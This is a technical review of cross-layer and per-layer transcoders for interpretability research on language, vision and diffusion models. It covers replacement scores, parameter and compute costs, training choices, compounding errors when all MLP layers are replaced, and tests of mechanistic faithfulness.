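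A harder test is to replace all the MLP outputs at once, without correcting any errors. With the largest CLT, this full replacement model's most likely next token matched 18L's on 50% of the test prompts. PLTs matched less often. The researchers only used prompts on which 18L predicts the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excludes very predictable tokens, where the two models would probably agree more often, so agreement on ordinary text could be well above 50%. It also excludes prompts that 18L gets wrong, so the test can't show whether the replacement makes the same mistakes.

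Replacement and completeness scores for attribution graphs were averaged over 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders gave the biggest improvement of any change in method. Adding latents brought large but diminishing returns.

These comparisons used equal numbers of latents, which favors CLTs. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about the same on others. That result is weaker but more relevant to someone with a fixed compute budget.

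### CLTs and PLTs on open models

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The paper is a joint review, published on Neuronpedia, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. On GPT-2 small, the PLTs had 131,072 latents per layer and the CLTs had 32,768. Across the model's 12 layers, the PLTs have 24 weight matrices and the CLT has 90, each a quarter of the size, so the CLT has about 6% fewer parameters.

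After 100 million training tokens, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs at the same sparsity, at least when no more than a few hundred latents were active per token. But the reviewers describe PLTs as "not dramatically worse". CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. Writing to several layers therefore seems to help beyond the extra parameters it usually adds, but the benefit is modest enough that PLTs remain a reasonable choice for a small project.

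The advantage of CLTs over PLTs is less clear outside language. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared them on ViT-B/32, a model that processes images as a sequence of patches. CLTs matched or slightly beat PLTs when they replaced activations only at the special token that summarizes the image, and the two behaved about the same when they replaced activations at every token.

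Lindsey and colleagues also looked for ways to get the same benefit with less compute. Skip transcoders seemed promising because the affine bypasses in later layers carry an early latent's output forward, as if the latent had extra decoders. On GPT-2, the bypasses lowered reconstruction error but didn't raise replacement scores much, and often lowered them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the bypasses also carry forward the errors of earlier layers. Anything a bypass reconstructs correctly lowers squared error, but influence that started in an error node doesn't count toward the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders outperformed plain PLTs, but by less than CLTs did. Better reconstruction from a bypass thus doesn't reliably lead to better attribution graphs.

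Another option is the incremental CLT, which has only one decoder per layer, applied to the sum of the latent activations from that layer and all earlier layers. It did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With a bypass added, it did about as well as ordinary CLTs, but the reviewers hadn't worked out why.

### The number of parameters

A cross-layer transcoder for a model with $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, because latents at layer 1 write to $L$ layers, latents at layer 2 to $L-1$, and so on. With the dimensions Zhuo and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B-Base (36 layers, 32,768 latents per layer and a residual stream of width 4,096), each encoder or decoder matrix has $32{,}768 \times 4{,}096 \approx 134$ million weights.

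| | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrices | 36 | 36 |
| Decoder matrices | 36 | 666 |
| Weights in total | 9.7 billion | 94.2 billion |
| Memory for weights and optimizer | 97 GB | 942 GB |

The CLT has 94.2 billion weights, almost ten times as many as the PLTs and about twelve times as many as the host, which has around 8 billion. PLTs with about 319,000 latents per layer would have the same number of weights.

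The last row assumes the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each weight. Lindsey and colleagues found that 16-bit weights worked well but that these averages generally had to stay in 32 bits, for a total of 10 bytes per weight. The CLT therefore needs at least twelve GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting gradients or activations. The PLTs would fit on two, and they can also be trained one layer at a time, at about 2.7 GB per layer. A CLT's layers can't be trained separately because latents from different layers contribute to the same prediction.

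Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. Training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours. They suspect that many of the decoder weights are redundant, and that shared linear maps from layer to layer might largely replace separate decoders.

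### One sparsity budget for all layers

When a CLT uses TopK, one has to decide how to divide the active latents among the layers. Giving every layer the same number is simple but wasteful if some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo and colleagues instead pool the latents from all layers and give each one a score,

$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(p_i^{\ell}, 0)\, \lVert w_i^{\ell} \rVert,$$

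where $p_i^{\ell}$ is the latent's value before selection. For each token, the CLT keeps the 360 latents with the highest scores, an average of ten per layer. The length $\lVert w_i^{\ell} \rVert$ affects only the selection. For example, a latent with a value of 2 and a total output direction of length 3 scores 6, so it beats one with a value of 4 and a length of 1, but it still activates at 2.

Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, each with a different way of choosing active latents. Per-Layer TopK, which keeps exactly ten latents in each layer, is a CLT rather than a set of PLTs.

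| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, at inference | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Sharing the budget lowers FVU by only 0.57 percentage points, a relative reduction of 2%. The replacement score rises by 0.04, or 7%, so the attribution graphs improve more than the average reconstruction. The scores are averages over 100 prompts, reported without error bars. It would take more training runs to know how reliable a difference of 0.04 is.

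The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, while the first few have an FVU of only about 5% to 12% with ten latents each. Cross-Layer TopK gives most of layers 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 latents each, which lowers FVU in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Layer 3 also gets nearly 14 latents although it is fairly easy to reconstruct, probably because its latents can write to all the layers above it.

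These extra latents come mainly from the last layers. The last nine layers all get worse, by up to 2.2 points, while the other 27 improve. This trade-off suits tracing circuits through the whole model, but someone mainly studying the last few layers may prefer a fixed number of latents per layer.

The poor result for JumpReLU on Qwen3 is evidence against only one way of training it. Zhuo and colleagues used McDougall and colleagues' penalty instead of the tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues. McDougall and colleagues' penalty becomes very weak as L0 approaches its target, so training stalled at 452 active latents instead of reaching 360. In the Neuronpedia review, JumpReLU with a tanh penalty was the best choice for CLTs on GPT-2, although it took more tuning than TopK.

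TopK has a practical advantage because finding the right penalty for JumpReLU can take several training runs, and each run takes a lot of compute for a large CLT.

### The quarter of the variance that remains

Even the best CLT in this comparison leaves 27% of the variance unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports a similar figure, about 25%, for both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In the Qwen3 attribution graphs, 38% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

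Larger CLTs reduce this slowly. Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of latents per layer, $m$, from 8,192 to 32,768 with $k = 10$, and the average number of active latents per layer, $k$, from 5 to 20 with $m = 32{,}768$. They found

$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}.$$

Doubling the number of latents $m$ cuts FVU by about 11%, from 27.1% to 24.2%. Doubling the number of active latents $k$ cuts it by about 9%, to 24.7%. If these trends continued, halving FVU by increasing $m$ alone would take $2^{1/0.16} \approx 76$ times as many latents, for a total of about 7 trillion weights. Halving it by increasing $k$ alone would take about 207 times as many active latents, or more than 2,000 per layer, which would be very hard to interpret.

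These calculations extrapolate far beyond the fourfold ranges that Zhuo and colleagues tested, so they give only a rough idea of the difficulty. Still, getting a much smaller error probably requires a different training method as well as a bigger CLT.

### Splitting a CLT across GPUs

Most CLTs are too big for one GPU. The usual solution is feature sharding, in which each GPU stores the encoder and decoder weights for some of the latents. Each GPU computes its latents' contributions to all the MLP outputs, and the GPUs then add their results. The network can easily become the bottleneck. Ameisen and colleagues warn that for a host model with L layers, a CLT needs L times as much network traffic as PLTs, even though each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic.

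Ordinary matrix multiplication also wastes a lot of work on inactive latents. With ten active latents in each of 36 layers, a token needs only 6,660 of the roughly 22 million vectors in the decoders. Zhuo and colleagues avoid both problems by splitting the encoder by latent but the decoder by output dimension. Each GPU can then compute its own slice of the final prediction, and the GPUs exchange only the active latents. They timed this on 128 GPUs with 8,192 tokens per step:

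| Set-up | Seconds per step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder both split by latent | 1.025 | 1.0 |
| Decoder split by output dimension, all latents multiplied | 0.552 | 1.9 |
| Same split, only active latents decoded | 0.355 | 2.9 |

By their formulas, the amount of arithmetic falls by a factor of about 56, so arithmetic can't take up most of the remaining time. Communication takes only 0.074 seconds, which suggests that moving weights in and out of memory now takes the most time.

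At 8,192 tokens per step, training on 3.2 billion tokens takes about 390,000 steps. If each step took as long as in the test, the speedup would shorten the run from 111 hours to 39. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller, because the CLT starts training with many more active latents and producing the activations on the host also takes time.

JumpReLU CLTs can also benefit from sparse decoding, but only once they are sparse enough. Draye and colleagues switch automatically from ordinary to sparse decoding during training. When the dictionary had 8 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, sparse decoding became faster below about 20 active latents. The threshold was about 50 at 16 times and about 100 at 32 times.

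### Practical choices when training

CLT-Forge is an open-source library for training CLTs and building attribution graphs from them. Draye and colleagues recommend the following settings, both with batches of 8,192 tokens on eight H100 GPUs:

| | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
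| Sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ | 2 | 12 |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Training time | 5 h 4 min | 17 h 35 min |
| Mean L0 (apparently per layer) | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Variance explained | 75% | 74.6% |

Across the two models, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Both are higher than the Qwen3 scores, but the host models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that their training method is better.

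The library's parameter-count formula leaves out the decoders that write to a latent's own layer, so anyone planning a run should count the parameters directly. For a 16-layer CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 48 times as many latents per layer as dimensions, the formula gives 27.4 billion weights, but the correct figure is 30.6 billion.

#### Normalization

MLP outputs are much larger in some layers than in others, so an unscaled sum of squared errors would mostly reflect the layers with the largest outputs. If one layer's outputs are ten times as long as another's, the same percentage error adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Draye and colleagues divide activations by a factor estimated from the first batches, which makes their length about 1. Zhuo and colleagues scale each layer's inputs and outputs to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the residual stream. This length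 is 64 for Qwen3-8B.

The choice affects the sparsity penalty, because $\tanh$ levels off at a fixed length. A latent that writes a tenth of a typical MLP output has length 0.1 under the first convention and 6.4 under the second. With $c = 4$, the penalty is still rising steeply at 0.1 but has leveled off by 6.4. Copying $\lambda$ and $c$ from a project that scales its activations differently is therefore unsafe.

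#### Dead latents

For JumpReLU, Draye and colleagues add a penalty that gives inactive latents a gradient:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e^{\tau} - p_i^{\ell}\right) \lVert w_i^{\ell} \rVert.$$

The threshold is $e^{\tau}$, and a latent below it adds its shortfall multiplied by the length of its output direction to the sum. With a threshold of 1, a latent at 0.2 whose output direction has length 2 adds 1.6, and one at 1.5 adds nothing. The library's recommendations for initialization and training come from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal note that presents its results as preliminary.

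A low count of dead latents can be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues caution that this kind of penalty can keep useless latents active. They recommend tracking a moving average of how often each latent activates, separately for each layer, which gives an earlier warning than waiting until a latent has been inactive for a long time.

For TopK, Zhuo and colleagues use an auxiliary loss instead. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 250 optimizer steps, or about 8.2 million tokens, and train the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. They also start with 3,600 active latents per token and reduce this to 360 over the first quarter of training, so that more latents are trained early on.

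Gradually increasing the sparsity penalty can lower explained variance during training even when the run is going well. In Draye and colleagues' GPT-2 run, explained variance peaked early and then fell as the penalty grew. Only the explained variance at the final L0 matters for comparing runs.

#### Storing and shuffling activations

Training a CLT requires the input and output of every MLP layer for every token. For Llama-3.2-1B, with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, this is 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 KB in 16-bit precision. Storing these activations for a billion tokens would take about 131 TB, in line with the 130 TB that Lindsey and colleagues give.

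Running the host again whenever activations are needed avoids storing them, but caching them on disk is faster if several training runs use the same activations. Draye and colleagues say that 8-bit numbers and compression reduced a cache of 300 million tokens from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. Their figures don't quite agree, since a 16-bit cache of that many tokens should take about 39 TB, and they give the maximum compression as a factor of 3.6. It's best to measure the cache size on a small sample before buying disks.

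The 8-bit format also introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. If that is relative to an activation's length, the squared error is only 1.6% of the squared length, which is small compared with the 25% of variance that the CLT fails to explain. If 12.5% is already a squared error, it is half as large as the unexplained variance and could limit how good the CLT can get.

Researchers disagree on whether shuffling activations is worth the effort. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without it was significantly worse, while Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping it made training less stable but had little effect on the final CLT. Shuffling within a buffer in memory is a reasonable compromise. Zhuo and colleagues kept activations for 163,840 tokens from many texts in a buffer, drew each batch from it at random and then refilled it.

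#### Choosing L0 for attribution graphs

Researchers usually prune attribution graphs before reading them, so the CLT doesn't have to provide all of the sparsity. Lindsey and colleagues found that the best graphs of a given size came from CLTs that were less sparse than the final graph. They estimate that L0 during training should be about 5 to 10 times the number of latents per token to be kept after pruning. To keep about 20 latents per token, for example, the training L0 would be 100 to 200.

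Draye and colleagues train on reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score. They tried training directly for a high score, which would be simpler, but the results were unstable and noisy.

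## Replacing all MLP layers at once

Attribution graphs don't show most of the damage from splicing, because researchers add each transcoder's error back in. Without this correction, replacing every MLP layer puts each transcoder's errors into the residual stream, which feeds all later layers. Training all the transcoders together on the model's output can make the added loss much smaller. But this reduction seems to come partly from the transcoders correcting each other's errors, and they work badly outside the conditions they were trained in.

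### How errors build up

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ of the original model, $\hat{x}^{\ell}$ the same stream in the replacement, and $\epsilon^{\ell} = \hat{x}^{\ell} - x^{\ell}$ the error. Leaving out attention and normalization,

$$\epsilon^{\ell} = \underbrace{\epsilon^{\ell-1}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell-1}) - \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell-1})}_{\text{response to the altered stream}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{TC}^{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell-1}) - \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell-1})}_{\text{new mistake}}.$$

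The inherited error stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The middle term would be present even if the transcoder at layer $\ell$ perfectly copied the original MLP layer, because the altered stream would also change the original layer's output. This term determines whether errors merely add up or compound.

Suppose every transcoder makes a new mistake of length 1, always in the same direction, and each layer's response lengthens or shortens the inherited error by a fixed percentage. The final error then depends heavily on depth:

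| Response to the inherited error | 4 layers | 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens it by 10% | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 4 | 36 |
| Lengthens it by 10% | 4.6 | 299 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart with four layers, but with 36 layers, the depth of Qwen3-8B, they differ by a factor of 30. These numbers aren't predictions, because real errors point in many directions and partly cancel, but they show why a test on a shallow model is poor evidence about a deep one.

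### Three protocols

Anyone who replaces several layers has to decide what each encoder should read. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

- **Clean-input:** every MLP layer is a transcoder, but each encoder reads the residual stream of the original model, which has to run alongside. An error at one layer never reaches the encoder of another.
- **Error-propagating:** every MLP layer is a transcoder, and each encoder reads the stream that the earlier transcoders have altered.
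- **Single-layer:** only one MLP layer is a transcoder, and the rest of the model is the original.

Their training logs call these modes parallel, cascading and independent, respectively.

In clean-input mode, the middle term of the equation disappears, and the error in the stream is the sum of the transcoders' separate errors. The same applies in an attribution graph, where every encoder reads the original stream because the errors are restored. A replacement that generates text by itself needs the error-propagating protocol because it has no original stream to read from.

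If each transcoder copied its MLP layer perfectly, the added loss would be zero under all three protocols. Good but imperfect copies should add the least loss when only one layer is replaced, and somewhat more when errors propagate than when inputs are clean. A very large difference between the clean-input and error-propagating results suggests a cause other than imperfect copying alone.

### Results with KL training

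Braun and colleagues inserted their end-to-end SAEs into GPT-2 small one at a time, so the SAEs couldn't interact. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same kind of loss, KL divergence to the original output, to whole sets of transcoders. They used the same four-layer, 67-million-parameter model on which they measured compute recovered. They trained BatchTopK PLTs and CLTs on 500 million tokens, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents per layer. They trained some sets with clean inputs and others with propagating errors. They also trained some PLTs one layer at a time.

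They then tested every set under every protocol. For the PLTs that trained together, the rises in cross-entropy were:

| Trained with | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Propagating errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

CLTs showed the same pattern. Overall, changing the protocol made the rise 3 to 20 times as large.

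A rise of 0.18 in loss means that, on geometric average, the replacement gives the correct next token about 16% less probability than the host does, and a rise of 0.32 means 27% less. With a rise of 2.9 to 3.5, the correct token gets only 1/18 to 1/33 of its original probability, so the replacement is useless as a language model.

Even the best matched result isn't close to the original model's performance. On the host model's training curve, a loss increase of 0.18 corresponds to training with between 12% and 27% of the pretraining compute, and an increase of 0.32 corresponds to slightly less than 8%.

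KL training seems to reduce the added loss more than local training does when transcoders are tested in the mode they were trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which decomposes the host model's weights, added less loss than locally trained transcoders at the same sparsity. It had no such advantage over KL-trained transcoders tested in their training mode.

### Does the damage simply add up?

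The PLTs that were trained one layer at a time performed best when only one was inserted, as in training, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average over the layers. Inserting all four together raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| One layer replaced, average | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Four times that | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| All four replaced | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Excess over addition | 0.04 (8%) | 0.23 (30%) |

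This assumes that the lower ends of both ranges come from the same transcoders, and likewise the upper ends. That is plausible, since sparser transcoders should do worse in both tests, but the published ranges don't confirm it. If so, most of the loss increase from replacing four layers is the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone, and compounding adds between a twelfth and a third of that sum.

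The algebra of KL divergence shows what can make the total differ from the sum. Let $c_{\ell}$ be the change in the output logits that the error at layer $\ell$ causes, and $y$ the original next-token distribution. If the errors are small and their effects on the logits add,

$$D_{KL} \approx \sum_{\ell} \tfrac{1}{2}\, c_{\ell}^{T} M c_{\ell} + \sum_{\ell < m} c_{\ell}^{T} M c_{m}, \qquad M = \mathrm{diag}(y) - y\,y^{T}.$$

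The first sum is the damage that each layer does by itself. The second depends on how the errors combine. If the errors are unrelated, the second sum averages out to zero and the total damage is just the first sum. If four equal errors push the output in the same direction, they do 16 times the damage of one, which is four times the first sum. If the errors push in opposite directions, the second sum is negative and the total can be smaller than the damage from a single layer.

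Joint training can exploit that second sum. No PLT trained by itself added less than 0.13 for one layer, so replacing four layers should add at least about 0.52. Sets trained together added as little as 0.32 with propagating errors and 0.18 with clean inputs, which is about what a single layer adds. The obvious explanation is that their errors partly cancel. The clean-input figure is also lower because later MLP layers can't react to the errors, so 0.32 is the fairer comparison.

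### Transcoders that correct each other

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that when transcoders are trained together and errors propagate from one to the next, each learns both to approximate its own MLP layer and to compensate for the systematic errors of the transcoders before it.

An invented model with two MLP layers shows how this works. The stream carries a single number, initially 1, and each layer adds a copy of the number it reads, so the stream goes from 1 to 2 to 4. The first transcoder is faulty and adds only 0.8. The second transcoder adds a fixed multiple of what it reads, and training on the output chooses that multiple:

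| Second transcoder | Multiple | Output, second layer only | Output, clean inputs | Output, propagating errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the MLP layer | 1.00 | **4.00** | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| Trained with clean inputs | 1.10 | 4.20 | **4.00** | 3.78 |
| Trained with propagating errors | 1.22 | 4.44 | 4.24 | **4.00** |

The exact copy of the second MLP layer gives the wrong output whenever the first transcoder is in place. A second-layer transcoder that exaggerates gives the right output, but only under the protocol it was trained with. Someone who looked only at the matched loss would prefer the transcoder that exaggerates, and might wrongly conclude that the second MLP layer multiplies its input by 1.22.

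The errors in this example stay small when the protocol changes, unlike those in the experiment. A real residual stream has hundreds of dimensions, so there is room for much larger errors that cancel. When errors propagate, an early transcoder could write something the host never writes, and the output loss wouldn't penalize it as long as a later transcoder reads it and removes it. If the later encoder reads the clean stream, nothing triggers the correction, and the early transcoder's addition reaches the output.

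Compensation may not explain the whole collapse. In clean-input training, no encoder reads the altered stream, so the loss barely penalizes an error that would badly disrupt a later MLP layer but hardly affects attention or the output directly. Such errors only start to matter when a later encoder reads them. They could explain, without any cancellation, why the clean-input sets did so much worse outside their own protocol than the sets trained with propagating errors.

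Unfamiliar encoder inputs alone are unlikely to have caused the collapse. The PLTs trained one layer at a time had never read an altered stream either, yet all four together added less than 1.0 to the loss, compared with 2.9 or more for the clean-input sets. While each PLT was being trained, the host's original later layers did read the altered stream, so the loss penalized errors that would have disturbed those layers. Something about training the layers together makes each layer's errors more harmful to the others.

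Whether the main cause is compensation or neglect, a low matched loss doesn't show that each transcoder copies the MLP layer it replaces. This matters most for attribution graphs, which use each transcoder as a description of its layer.

### Interpretability after KL training

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the latents using intruder detection. They chose intruders that roughly matched the other texts in density of activity, so the judge couldn't use density as a clue. Latents from KL-trained PLTs and CLTs did worse than latents from locally trained ones. One would expect this if some of the latents exist to correct errors, since the texts on which a particular error occurs may not share a recognizable theme.

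The lower similarity across random seeds is harder to interpret, because the KL-trained PLTs and CLTs in that comparison trained in different modes. All had 16 active latents per layer and about 4,000 latents in each dictionary, with five seeds for each method:

| | Local training | KL training | Mode of the KL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 0.81 | 0.44 | One layer at a time |
| CLTs | 0.61 | 0.35 | All layers together, clean inputs |

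The output loss itself is a more likely cause of the drop in similarity (last column) than compensation, since Braun and colleagues' pure end-to-end SAEs also differed between seeds without any other dictionary to interact with. Compensation can't explain the drop for the PLTs, because their transcoders never trained together and so had no other transcoder's errors to correct. Their similarity still fell by 0.37, more than the 0.26 for CLTs.

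The weight decomposition, which also trains on the output, doesn't do much better on this test. Its vectors had similarities of 0.48 and 0.52 between seeds, well above the roughly 0.13 of untrained vectors but far below those of locally trained PLTs.

### How far to trust the comparison

The weight decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues propose is an alternative to transcoders. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that sum to the original matrix. Training then requires the output to stay about the same when any pieces that are unnecessary for a given token are removed, including when the removals are chosen to change the output as much as possible. Because the pieces are parts of the host model's own weights and use its own nonlinearities, they are less able than transcoders to compute something different from the host.

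This method raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. Clean-input PLTs with 16 active latents did better in their own mode, adding 0.23 compared with 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the difference as an expected drawback of faithfulness, since transcoders that specialize in one pattern of errors will do better on it. That explanation is reasonable, but a method can also be stable because it is equally inaccurate everywhere. It's also slightly odd that replacing a single layer is almost as harmful as replacing all four.

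The weight decomposition also trained on about 26 times as many tokens as the transcoders. The appendix lists 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 13 billion tokens. More data might have lowered the transcoders' losses, although training would still have rewarded them for canceling each other's errors. The transcoders did have an experienced trainer, Bart Bussmann, who is one of the inventors of BatchTopK.

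A more serious limit is that all these results come from one small, four-layer model, and a 36-layer model might show different ratios. In their online summary, Bushnaq and colleagues say only that their approach compares "somewhat favourably" with PLTs and CLTs. The evidence for the collapse under a changed protocol is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of methods, because it compares transcoders with themselves, and loss differences of more than 1.0 are unlikely to come from poor tuning.

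### Vision transformers

Local training does not directly optimize transcoders to correct each other's errors in the model's output, but they can still hold up fairly well when errors propagate. In the 18-layer language model of Ameisen and colleagues, replacing all MLP layers with the largest CLT preserved the original model's most likely token on half of the test prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports more detailed results for two 12-layer versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes.

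The transcoders trained on clean activations, but the test let errors propagate, a procedure the paper calls cascaded replacement. These are the percentages of images that ViT-B/32, the version with larger image patches, classified correctly when transcoders with 128 active latents replaced the MLP layers at every token:

| MLP layers replaced | CIFAR-100, PLTs | CIFAR-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, PLTs | ImageNet-100, CLT |
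|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 61.7 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Last 2 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Last 5 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Last 9 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| All 12 | 53.9 | 51.1 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

Replacing the last five layers barely reduces performance, but replacing all 12 reduces it by 8 to 12 percentage points on these two datasets and by about 4 points on a third, COCO. With all 12 replaced, PLTs do slightly better than the CLT on all three datasets, so the CLT's ability to write to several layers doesn't protect against compounding errors here.

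The size of each layer's own error doesn't explain the pattern. On CIFAR-100, the CLT reconstructs roughly the eighth to tenth layers worst, leaving about 14% of the variance unexplained, yet these are among the five layers it can replace with almost no drop in accuracy. In the first layer, it leaves at most 4% unexplained. But replacing the first three layers as well, which takes the total from nine to all 12, lowers accuracy by another 3.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 on ImageNet-100.

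This is expected if errors compound, because an early error passes through more replaced layers. But CLIP's design also reduces the effect of errors in late layers. CLIP classifies the image from a single summary token, so an error at an image patch matters only if attention later moves it to that token. No attention follows the last MLP layer, so a transcoder's errors at the patches there don't affect the classification.

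Replacing all 12 MLP layers only at the summary token left accuracy within half a point of the original for both PLTs and the CLT. The paper suggests that the summary token's final representation draws on many layers, so an error at any one of them matters less. It may also help that the patches still go through the original MLP layers, and attention keeps bringing nearly correct information from them to the summary token.

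A small difference in average reconstruction can become a large difference in a full replacement. On ImageNet-100, the version of CLIP with smaller patches, ViT-B/16, classifies 84.3% of images correctly. With CLTs in place of all 12 MLP layers at every token, the results depended on the activation function:

| Activation function | Variance unexplained | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
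| JumpReLU | 5.0% | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| TopK | 5.5% | 80.9% | 3.4 |
| TopK by absolute value, keeping negative latents | 9.2% | 70.8% | 13.6 |

The last CLT leaves less than twice as much variance unexplained as the first, but its drop in accuracy is 11 times as large. JumpReLU does not fix the number of active latents, so some of its lead could come from using more of them. Either way, the average FVU would have been a poor guide to the drop in accuracy.

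Accuracy also doesn't fall when the correct class loses much of its probability but still ranks first among the 100 classes, so these results can't be compared directly with rises in a language model's loss. They still suggest that local training on clean inputs doesn't lead to the sudden collapse that Bushnaq and colleagues found after clean-input KL training. Running both kinds of training on the same deep language model would test this better.

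### An image generator

In a diffusion model, errors can accumulate across denoising steps as well as across layers, because the model turns noise into an image by running the same network repeatedly, each time on the previous step's result. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], which uses four steps. Its first 19 blocks each have one MLP layer for image tokens and another for text tokens, and they built their attribution graphs from the transcoders for 16 of these blocks. If all of those transcoders ran uncorrected, an image would pass through 64 replaced layers, 16 at each of the four steps.

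For their graphs, Mazur and colleagues add the cached errors back, so the errors appear as error nodes instead of accumulating. When they traced what activates a latent at image tokens, error nodes accounted for 30% of the total and latents for 46%. At text tokens, latents accounted for 84%. The errors include what the procedure cut to keep the graphs manageable, so the 30% isn't purely reconstruction error. The result still suggests that the MLP layers would be harder to replace at image tokens than at text tokens.

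Their experiments on generated images use something close to the single-layer protocol. To suppress or amplify a latent, they run the transcoder only in the MLP layer that contains it and leave the other layers unchanged. Suppressing latents for "cat" in the text tokens removed the cat from 72% of images when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two. Errors in the text transcoders would probably also do most of their damage in the early steps.

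These 32 transcoders cover 16 of FLUX's 57 blocks, so much of the model would remain unchanged even with all of them in place. Mazur and colleagues didn't have the compute to train transcoders for another 38 blocks, which process image and text together.

The activations entering an MLP layer differ considerably from one denoising step to the next. The original layer handles them all without any direct information about the step, but Mazur and colleagues had to give each transcoder the step as an extra input. Without it, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. A sparse replacement can therefore fit an MLP layer well on one distribution of inputs and poorly on another, even when no other transcoder has altered the residual stream.

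## Testing whether the replacement computes in the same way as the model

A replacement can give almost the same output as the host model while computing it by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the steps agree, and no measure of loss captures it. A practitioner can test it by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects, by checking the method on a model whose steps researchers already know, and by trying inputs unlike the dictionary's training data.

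### Why equal output doesn't imply equal steps

Many algorithms can sort a list and return the same result through different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this comparison to explain why transcoders, which model computation, are riskier than SAEs, which only describe activations. Local training limits how far a transcoder's steps can differ from the host model's, because the transcoder has to match the host's activations after every nonlinearity, but it can still use a different mechanism within a single layer.

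Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate, $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on it normally learns these two latents for every coordinate. He then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent for it:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

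The original layer doesn't treat $p$ specially, so this latent describes a step that the layer doesn't perform. Training favors it because it reconstructs $p$ with one active latent instead of three. For example, if $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and no other latent is active on $p$, the reconstruction of $p$ is perfect. But if the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the original layer rises, by 0.1, while the latent raises all three outputs.

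In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorization depended on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure. He could remove the extra latent by also penalizing differences between the layer's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) and the transcoder's. He calls the note very preliminary, and he doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably blurs it in real models.

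This problem can also arise without transcoders. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that optimizing only for small circuits and good task performance can produce misleading explanations.

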